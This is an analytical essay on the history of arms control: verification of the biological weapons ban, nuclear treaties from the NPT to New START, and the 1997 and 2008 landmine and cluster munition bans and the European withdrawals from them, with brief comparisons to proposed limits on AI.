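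Soviet leaders evidently did not share the American view that a vast nuclear arsenal made biological weapons redundant, though they had such an arsenal too. The American decision rested on Washington's own judgement of the weapons' value, which gave other governments no reason to comply. A state that values a weapon more highly can sign the treaty, welcome its rival's disarmament and carry on in secret. It may even gain more from cheating once its rival no longer has the weapon.

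The Soviet case also weakens the argument that states will give up weapons they cannot control, because the danger of losing control restrains only governments that believe in it and expect to have something left to lose. A government should hesitate to use a weapon whose effects might spread to its own people, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a similar argument about losing control of it. But Soviet scientists prepared smallpox and plague, the kind of agent most likely to spread beyond its target. Either Soviet leaders thought they could protect their own population, or they planned to use the weapons only in a war so destructive that the spread of disease would hardly matter. In 1969 the Council's staff had called the second possibility "a credible but tenuous threat".

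Scharre and Lamberth count the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, despite its violators. They have a reasonable case, because few states have built these weapons and armies have hardly ever used them. It is less certain how much the Convention contributed, since many governments may have shared the American view of the weapons' value.

### Attempts to add verification

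States began negotiating a legally binding protocol on verification in the 1990s. The talks collapsed in 2001, after the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft that July. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that the measures could verify compliance and feared they would interfere with defensive research and expose companies' confidential information.

Inspectors at a defence laboratory might learn which diseases the United States could not yet treat, and at a drug company they might see valuable strains and production methods. Inspections thorough enough to catch a programme like Biopreparat would have increased both risks. The American objections fit Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, though they concerned commercial secrets as well as military ones. Many scientists and arms control analysts criticised the decision, and chemical companies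 had already accepted inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a chemical inspector can often settle a question by testing for a listed poison, whereas finding a dangerous microbe in a vaccine laboratory proves little about what it will be used for.

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block it. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and added a session for February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that, by August, Iran and Russia were the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Delegates also disagreed about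 trade restrictions and about who could pay into a fund for scientific cooperation.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They are further from verification than that figure suggests. The agreement is provisional until they accept the whole text, and much of the remaining text is contentious. The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, but the August negotiations on verification were about which subjects future discussions might cover.

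The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all the parties will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether they should work through the Geneva Protocol instead, although it does not forbid possession.

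## Nuclear weapons: limits without abolition

The United States could renounce germ weapons in 1969 partly because it still had nuclear ones. Nothing can replace nuclear weapons in the same way. The first five states to build them have all kept them, but they have accepted some limits. They agreed to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles, gave up most of their missile defences and later destroyed a whole class of missiles.

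### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has different rules for two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other party promises never to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Some proposals for AI would create a similar two-tier system.

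States without the bomb had reasons to accept such an unequal bargain. Each was safer if its neighbours also went without, and many had a superpower's protection. The nuclear states gained more obviously, since the treaty kept their group small and took no weapons from them. China's first test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits that surprise with getting them to work together on the treaty. It also cites Coe and Vaynman (2015), who argue that the superpowers colluded and restrained their own allies.

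By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the treaty required very little of the five but much more of countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Experts have continued to predict a rapid spread of nuclear weapons. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) criticizes such forecasts for taking too little account of research on why governments have renounced these weapons.

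### Whether the treaty restrains its members

A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses little by joining the NPT, so members might have few weapons programmes even if the treaty restrained nobody. Downs and colleagues raise this objection, a selection effect, about treaties in general. The NPT's early years lend it some support. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first, and some of them had active weapons programmes, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined.

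Statistical studies have disagreed about the treaty's effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 studies, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the list, tried to deal with selection in their own 2016 study. They treated each country in each year as one observation and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired members with very similar non-members, to imitate an experiment in which chance decides who joins. They estimated that in a given year, a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons and a member had a 1.14 per cent chance.

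A government that secretly wants a bomb has every reason to hide it, so it can look the same in the data as one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot fully measure what states want. Their tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would need quite a large effect to reverse the result. A secret wish for the bomb could easily have such an effect, because it influences both whether a government joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme. Recoding a handful of cases can also change the findings, because few states have built the bomb and historians are unsure when some programmes began and ended.

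The treaty's members included states that wanted nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria all pursued them secretly while they were members. South Korea ratified in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme, which it later dropped, probably more because of American pressure than because of the treaty. Iran's monarchy ratified in 1970, and the revolutionaries who overthrew it in 1979 inherited the commitment. Such a government can legally leave, but leaving would alert its enemies.

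No state has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, but Iraq came close. By 1991, according to CSIS, it had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared. The agency then began to look for undeclared sites too, and in 1997 it adopted a protocol that gives inspectors more access in countries that accept it. The agency still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

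The treaty probably restrains some states, though by less than Fuhrmann and Lupu's nearly sixfold difference suggests. It would be useful even if it only separated states that want nuclear weapons from those that don't, because a state that refuses to join, or expels inspectors, gives others a warning.

The US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards may make other states less willing to accept inspection, because they may conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it. The agency has since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says the war made inspections impossible, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

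The same dispute prevented agreement at the conference that reviewed the treaty in April and May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The draft said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on those words, while Iran rejected them and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous". That may be too gloomy, since the delegates still supported the treaty itself and only North Korea has ever left it. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames the habit of letting one regional quarrel decide the outcome.

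### Satellites and SALT I

The superpowers found it harder to agree on limits to their own arsenals, because both relied on those weapons. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could confirm Soviet compliance.

The two governments eventually found several ways round this problem.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking |
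|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Land-based missile launchers: 1,054 American, about 1,618 Soviet. Submarine launchers: at most 710 American, 950 Soviet | Satellites |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each (one from a 1974 protocol), with up to 100 interceptors per site | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | Satellites, declarations, inspectors at bases and at one factory on each side |
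| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total | Satellites, data exchanges, up to 18 inspections a year |

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range missiles, long-range bombers and defences against them. The American plan involved inspectors at weapons factories, and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the interim agreement, which had no inspectors.

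Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. By 1972 both sides had satellites good enough to count missile silos and submarines, which took a long time to build and were hard to hide. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads because a satellite could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or see how many warheads a missile carried. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own launchers, so the agreement in effect legally protected spying from space.

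The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States was ahead in both. Over the next few years both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew steeply although the number of launchers hardly changed. Multiple warheads made each permitted missile more dangerous, whereas cruisers had been a weaker substitute for battleships.

Better satellites probably explain only part of why SALT I succeeded where Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal failed. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space since 1960. Johnson's freeze also covered missile production and design, which no satellite could check, so SALT I would have been easier to verify even without better cameras. The freeze would also have required the Soviet Union to accept inferiority, since the United States had several times as many long-range missiles in 1964. By 1972 the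 Soviet Union had caught up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a stronger side can compensate a weaker one for accepting a limit, but Johnson's proposal offered no compensation. Better satellites made it possible to verify SALT I, but rough equality probably did more to make the Soviet Union want it.

### The ABM Treaty

Alongside the interim agreement, the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted systems for shooting down long-range missiles. Both governments had reason to want such a defence. When American officials proposed limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow, and the United States soon planned one of its own.

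Both governments came to doubt that missile defence would make them safer. A rival could overwhelm a defence by adding warheads, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. A partial defence could also make a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side's defence can stop 300. The defence is of little use if the other side launches all 1,000. But if its owner attacks first and destroys 700 of them on the ground, the defence might stop the remaining 300. Each side would then have reason to fear a surprise attack and to consider launching one first.

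Soviet leaders feared that American engineers would build the better defence, while Nixon wanted to slow the growth of Soviet missile forces, and his own defence plan had barely survived in the Senate. Each side therefore gave up something it might have wanted in order to stop the other from having it. As with battleships, the limit was acceptable because a defence was valuable mainly if the rival did not respond, and both sides expected a response.

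The treaty prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two small systems. The United States completed one, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months. Each side could check these limits by satellite because missile defences need very large radars. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar was a breach, but admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down.

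The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. By then it was worried about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, which a small defence might stop, and it expected little reaction from a weakened Russia. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled new weapons designed to evade missile defences and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. Russia evidently still thought it should respond to missile defences by building weapons that could overcome them.

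### Intermediate-range missiles

The Soviet SS-20 and the American missiles meant to counter it in Europe could reach targets across the continent. Satellites were much less useful for monitoring these weapons because their launchers were vehicles that could move at night. Only inspectors could confirm that a state had destroyed its stock and was not making more.

In the first talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended no inspections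 at all.

When talks resumed in 1985, both sides reconsidered the danger of inspection. The United States narrowed its inspection proposal to one factory on each side, plus bases and other sites named in the treaty. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, also assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors stayed at the gate, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was the forbidden type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

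The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in December 1987, led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. It also allowed short-notice inspections for 13 years, starting at 20 a year. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles. A ban usually needs more monitoring than a cap, but they accepted this risk because a few hidden missiles would have mattered little when each side kept thousands of long-range warheads.

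The first talks had other problems too. The United States had nothing in Europe comparable to the Soviet SS-20s, so it was asking Moscow to scrap deployed missiles in exchange for planned ones. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. By 1987 both sides had missiles to trade, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending. Coe and Vaynman's best evidence that inspection also mattered is that the two sides were still arguing about it after agreeing on which missiles to eliminate.

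The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. It also complained that China, which had never been a party, could build such missiles without limit.

### New START and the end of the caps

New START took effect in 2011 and limited warheads directly. Satellites alone could not have verified that limit. Inspectors chose one missile at a base, and the host country removed its nose cone and covered the objects inside. The inspectors could then count the warheads without seeing their design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or retired missiles.

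The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. He complained that the West was asking to inspect bomber bases that it was helping Ukraine to attack. This complaint may have been partly a pretext, since he also wanted to put pressure on Washington over the war. But a government whose bases are under attack has good reason not to let its enemy's main supporter inspect them. For the treaty's last three years, each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but could not count the warheads inside its missiles.

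New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but President Donald Trump declined, saying he wanted a "new era of arms control" that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American testing. By August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, Aleshin reports. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

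On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. No negotiations on limits are under way.

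China has the least reason to want nuclear limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze at those levels would leave China much further behind than the Washington treaty left Japan. Japan also wanted limits in 1921 because it expected to lose an arms race, a motive China lacks. The Soviet Union was in a similar position to China's in 1964 and agreed to limits only after it had caught up.

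In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball suggests that all five NPT nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check most of the freeze on missiles and bombers, but checking the promise about warheads would probably require inspections like those Russia stopped.

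### Stigma against use and against possession

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to a taboo, as they do the rarity of gas warfare. American leaders did not always regard the bomb as unusable. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use it as one would use a bullet. Yet the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although none of their opponents on the battlefield could retaliate with them.

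These cases do not prove that the taboo was responsible. In Korea, American commanders lacked good targets and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war with the Soviet Union. The Soviets might also have retaliated on their allies' behalf. In Vietnam, the enemy's troops were scattered through forests, where a nuclear weapon would have achieved little. Leaders also feared setting a precedent that would one day hurt their own country. Still, leaders who expected political disgrace from using the bomb had one more reason to refrain, and that reason seems to have grown stronger since Eisenhower's time.

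This stigma applies to using nuclear weapons much more than to having them. The nuclear powers say they keep these weapons to prevent nuclear war, so they can condemn such a war without giving up any warheads, as they did in Shenzhen. Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Xi went further there and called for a complete prohibition. China was rapidly expanding its own arsenal at the time.

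The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, is an attempt to extend the stigma to possession. It forbids its parties to make, have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any member of NATO, which relies on American weapons for protection. According to Arete News, the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with an agreement to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but delegates put off creating a fund to pay for it.

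The treaty's supporters can take some hope from the history of poison gas, where a ban on possession eventually followed the ban on use. But by then the largest holders of gas no longer depended on it, whereas the nuclear-armed states still depend on their nuclear weapons. The stigma against possessing nuclear weapons has so far taken hold mainly in countries that have none.

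## Landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of the nuclear prohibition treaty copied a method that had worked better for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners and middle-sized powers wrote each ban without the United States, Russia or China, and hoped that stigma would influence the states that stayed outside. Unlike the parties to the nuclear treaty, many states that signed these bans owned the weapons and destroyed them. Since March 2025, however, five European governments have left one or both bans because they fear a Russian invasion.

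### How the bans came about

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. Armies use these mines to slow infantry and to stop soldiers from clearing anti-vehicle mines by hand. The mines can still kill farmers and children decades after a war.

States first tried to restrict how landmines were used. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) required armies to keep mines away from towns unless the mines were near a military target or in a marked or fenced minefield. Scharre and Lamberth call the results "a miserable failure". Many armies ignored the rules, and some mined civilian areas on purpose. By the mid-1990s, an estimated 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, though the estimates were probably too high.

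An American veterans' foundation and a German charity agreed in 1991 to campaign together for a ban, and a year later six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. At France's request, the CCW's members reviewed their protocol on landmines. They decide by consensus, and only 14 states supported a ban at the 1995 conference, so in 1996 they adopted tighter rules that still allowed the mines. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons also require consensus.

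Canada then pursued the issue outside that forum. In October 1996 it invited 50 states and 24 observers to Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by calling for a finished treaty by the end of 1997.

In November 1996, Austria sent governments a draft treaty. Ten states, including Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, formed a core group to promote it. In December the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to none, with ten abstentions, to pursue a ban. At Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration that the treaty must completely ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. They had therefore settled its main content before formal negotiations opened in Oslo in September (Casey-Maslen 2010, *Convention on the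 Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*).

The United States asked the Oslo conference for exceptions to the landmine ban, including one for Korea, and the other delegations refused. At the CCW, the United States could have blocked agreement until it got them, but the Oslo conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States did not.

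Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007. These weapons scatter small bombs, called submunitions, which often fail to explode and then act like mines. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that American and British aircraft dropped 380,000 submunitions during the Kosovo war of 1999. Even at the official failure rate of 5 per cent, that would have left nearly 20,000 on the ground. The CCW's members again failed to agree. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) lists the meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington that prepared a separate treaty. In December 2008, 94 states signed that treaty.

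Leaving out the great powers made agreement easier because nobody had to satisfy the states that valued the weapons most, but it also meant that the treaties did not bind those states. The campaigners bet that a clear rule with many supporters would influence non-members more than a weak rule that everyone accepted.

### Absolute bans with exceptions in the definitions

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, known as the Ottawa Convention, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It allows no reservations, so a party cannot keep a right to retaliate with mines, as many states did with gas under the Geneva Protocol. The cluster munitions treaty also uses the words "never under any circumstances" in its ban.

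The main exceptions in both treaties are in the definitions. The Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This leaves out mines designed for vehicles, which remain lawful even when fitted with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tries to move it and can kill a soldier or deminer. The definition also leaves out mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

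The exception for cluster munitions is more technical. Under the text in the UK Government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), a weapon that releases explosive submunitions escapes the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself
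- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it

These conditions exempt some sensor-fuzed munitions, which detect a vehicle and fire at it instead of scattering small bombs over an area. Australia insisted on an exception that would cover its own artillery shell, which releases two anti-tank submunitions.

Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters put the exceptions in the definitions because a total prohibition carries more stigma. Campaigners could say "no cluster munitions", while governments kept some weapons their armies wanted. An exception in the main rule, such as permission to use mines in Korea, would have suggested that mines were acceptable when a country needed them enough. Leaving anti-vehicle mines out of the definition avoided this by treating them as a different weapon.

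The cluster munitions exception also had a humanitarian justification. A shell with two submunitions that search for tanks and then deactivate themselves endangers civilians much less than a bomb with hundreds of unreliable ones. The case for exempting anti-vehicle mines was weaker, because they kill civilians in cars and buses. States still disagree about whether the mine ban covers an anti-vehicle mine so sensitive that a person can set it off.

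This kind of drafting suited weapons that already existed, because negotiators knew which shells and mines their armies held and could base tests on them. Drafters of a pre-emptive ban, such as the 1899 declaration on gas, have no existing weapons to work from.

The parties agreed to only limited verification. Casey-Maslen reports that at a meeting in Bonn in April 1997 some governments thought detailed checks were essential, while others thought a clear humanitarian rule mattered more. As a compromise, each party reports its stocks and minefields every year, but there are no routine inspections. If a breach is suspected, a majority of the parties can send up to nine experts to investigate. The experts must give 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days, and the host may protect sensitive equipment and areas.

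A country can easily hide a few thousand mines in a shed. The signatories could accept that risk because a hidden stock of mines would not decide a war, and because others tend to find out once an army lays them. Coe and Vaynman's model likewise implies that a limit on a less valuable weapon needs less monitoring.

### Doubts about the mines' military value

Campaigners argued that armies would lose little from a ban. In *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the retired British brigadier Patrick Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Border minefields were expensive and dangerous to maintain, and worked only if troops watched them constantly and could fire on anyone trying to cross. He also found that even professional armies struggled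 to mark and map their mines properly in battle. In the same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

This evidence has limits. The Red Cross was campaigning for a ban when it commissioned the study, and the retired commanders no longer had to defend anything. Blagden's test was also strict, because hardly any single munition decides a war, and a mine that delays an attack by a few hours may still be worth having. The American government continued to argue that it needed mines in Korea, where a large army might attack across a short border.

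Governments' beliefs at the time better explain why they signed. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many states felt they were giving up weapons they no longer used. That fits western Europe, where few governments expected an invasion, but it fits Finland less well, since Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had planned to defend it partly with mines. Finland joined the treaty only in 2012, and two years later, after Russia seized Crimea, it was already suggesting that it might leave.

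The treaty still required states to destroy the mines they had stockpiled. Canada destroyed its 92,551 mines in the year it signed. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. By Downs and colleagues' standard, this was deeper cooperation than the Biological Weapons Convention required of the United States, although many of the mines were old and states may have wanted to get rid of them anyway.

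### Whether stigma influenced the states outside

The United States provides the best evidence that it did. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it offered some to Ukraine in 2024. It also gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. In 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which it would have had no reason to do if it considered them an ordinary weapon.

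American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan may also have avoided mines for a practical reason, since they were mostly attacking or patrolling and mines would have got in their way. But a lack of immediate need explains less well why the United States also restricted its future use and exports of mines. Stigma probably influenced these policies more than it influenced what troops did in the field.

The record of other non-members is mixed. In 2009 the General Assembly supported the treaty's implementation by 160 votes to none. Among them, China voted in favour, and Russia and the United States abstained. Casey-Maslen wrote soon afterwards that all three were in practice respecting many of the treaty's provisions. But voting for a resolution, or abstaining, required nothing of them. Russia had laid mines in Chechnya after the treaty opened for signature, and Myanmar's army had gone on using them.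 The stigma seems to have most affected governments that cared what the treaty's members thought, especially the United States, many of whose allies had joined.

The stigma on cluster munitions was weaker. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no signatory had used them and that 29 countries had destroyed their stocks, but Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia had used them. The ban had a limited influence on American policy. In 2008 the United States promised that within ten years it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 it began sending older cluster munitions to Ukraine.

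### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its exit took effect on 6 March 2025 (United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2025). In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2024), Lithuania said it had signed early in the hope that "all the other States in the region would also join". But Russia stayed out, as did Lithuania's allies Poland, Latvia and Estonia.

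That same month, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. In December 2025, the three Baltic states became the first states to leave it. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

The Ottawa Convention requires a state that withdraws to give "a full explanation of the reasons". The five withdrawing states all cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cited the country's "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment" in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, called Russia "the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe", according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania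 tells UN of pulling from landmine ban treaty*.

The war in Ukraine gave these governments a reason to reconsider the military value of mines. In 2023 deep Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian offensive. Blagden had warned that a minefield needs constant observation and fire, and small drones can now supply both more cheaply than soldiers could in 1996. But the Russian minefields also contained many anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so the offensive's failure does not show how much the anti-personnel mines added. Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Karolis Aleksa, said the country would buy both kinds for hundreds of millions of euros, including tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

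Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make anti-personnel mines, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Finland and Lithuania also hoped to supply them to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the 2022 restrictions on US use of these mines. His memo allowed the United States to use them anywhere in the world and let commanders decide when to lay "non-persistent" ones. The treaty forbids these too, although they deactivate themselves after a time.

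Ukraine belongs to the Ottawa Convention and cannot leave while it is at war. Any member state may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

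The other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension at their meeting in Geneva that December. They declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to keep working within it. Their legal case looks strong, since a promise to refrain "under any circumstances" would mean little if a party could suspend it when attacked. Ukraine's complaint is also understandable. It had given up the right to use a weapon that its invader was using against it, and under the treaty it could only wait for the war to end. ABC News reports that researchers for Landmine Monitor, the landmine campaign's annual report, found that Ukraine has been using the mines.

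The exit rule makes it harder to abandon the treaty in wartime, but it may also have encouraged the other withdrawals. A government that expects an invasion has to leave at least six months before it comes, or it will have to fight under the ban.

### Casualties in 2025

Landmine Monitor 2026 counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most since 2020. The total was 10 per cent higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians, and half of the civilians were children.

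The withdrawals did not cause this rise, because the earliest took effect only in the last week of 2025. Just over half the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which belongs to the treaty. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after Assad fell. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the worldwide total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use is a fair explanation for Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, but mines from the factories planned in Finland and Lithuania cannot have caused any casualties in 2025.

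Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines during the year, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

### Did the stigma fail?

A pessimistic reading of the withdrawals is that stigma restrains states only while a weapon seems unnecessary. Geography supports this reading. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and all six belonged to the Ottawa Convention. All but Norway have left. Domestic opinion does not seem to have held the five back much. Lithuania's parliament approved the exit with 107 votes in favour and three abstentions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania exits anti-personnel mine convention amid Russo-Belarusian threats* (2025).

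Norway is an important exception. It borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties, so such a border does not force a government to leave. But Norway's border is short, remote and easier to defend than Lithuania's, so it may have needed the mines less. It had also helped to create both treaties, so leaving may have posed a greater risk to its reputation. The American reversal fits the pessimistic reading less well, because no army is about to invade the United States. A change of government probably explains it better than a change in the threat.

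The ban has nonetheless survived. It still has 162 parties, and while the five were leaving, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. The states that left also took care to justify their decision. Finland promised to go on supporting the convention's humanitarian aims. Lithuania (2025) told the Geneva meeting that withdrawal was a "sovereign decision". In an earlier statement, it had promised to leave "in a transparent and legal manner" and pointed to its work helping Ukraine to clear mines.

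Most of the states that stayed in the treaty do not expect an invasion, so they give up little by keeping the ban. The number of parties is therefore little evidence of whether stigma can hold back a government that wants the weapon. The departing states' justifications are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the treaty requires a state to explain why it is leaving. But Finland and Lithuania also promised to keep supporting mine clearance, which the treaty did not require. They evidently expected other governments to disapprove and wanted to limit the damage.

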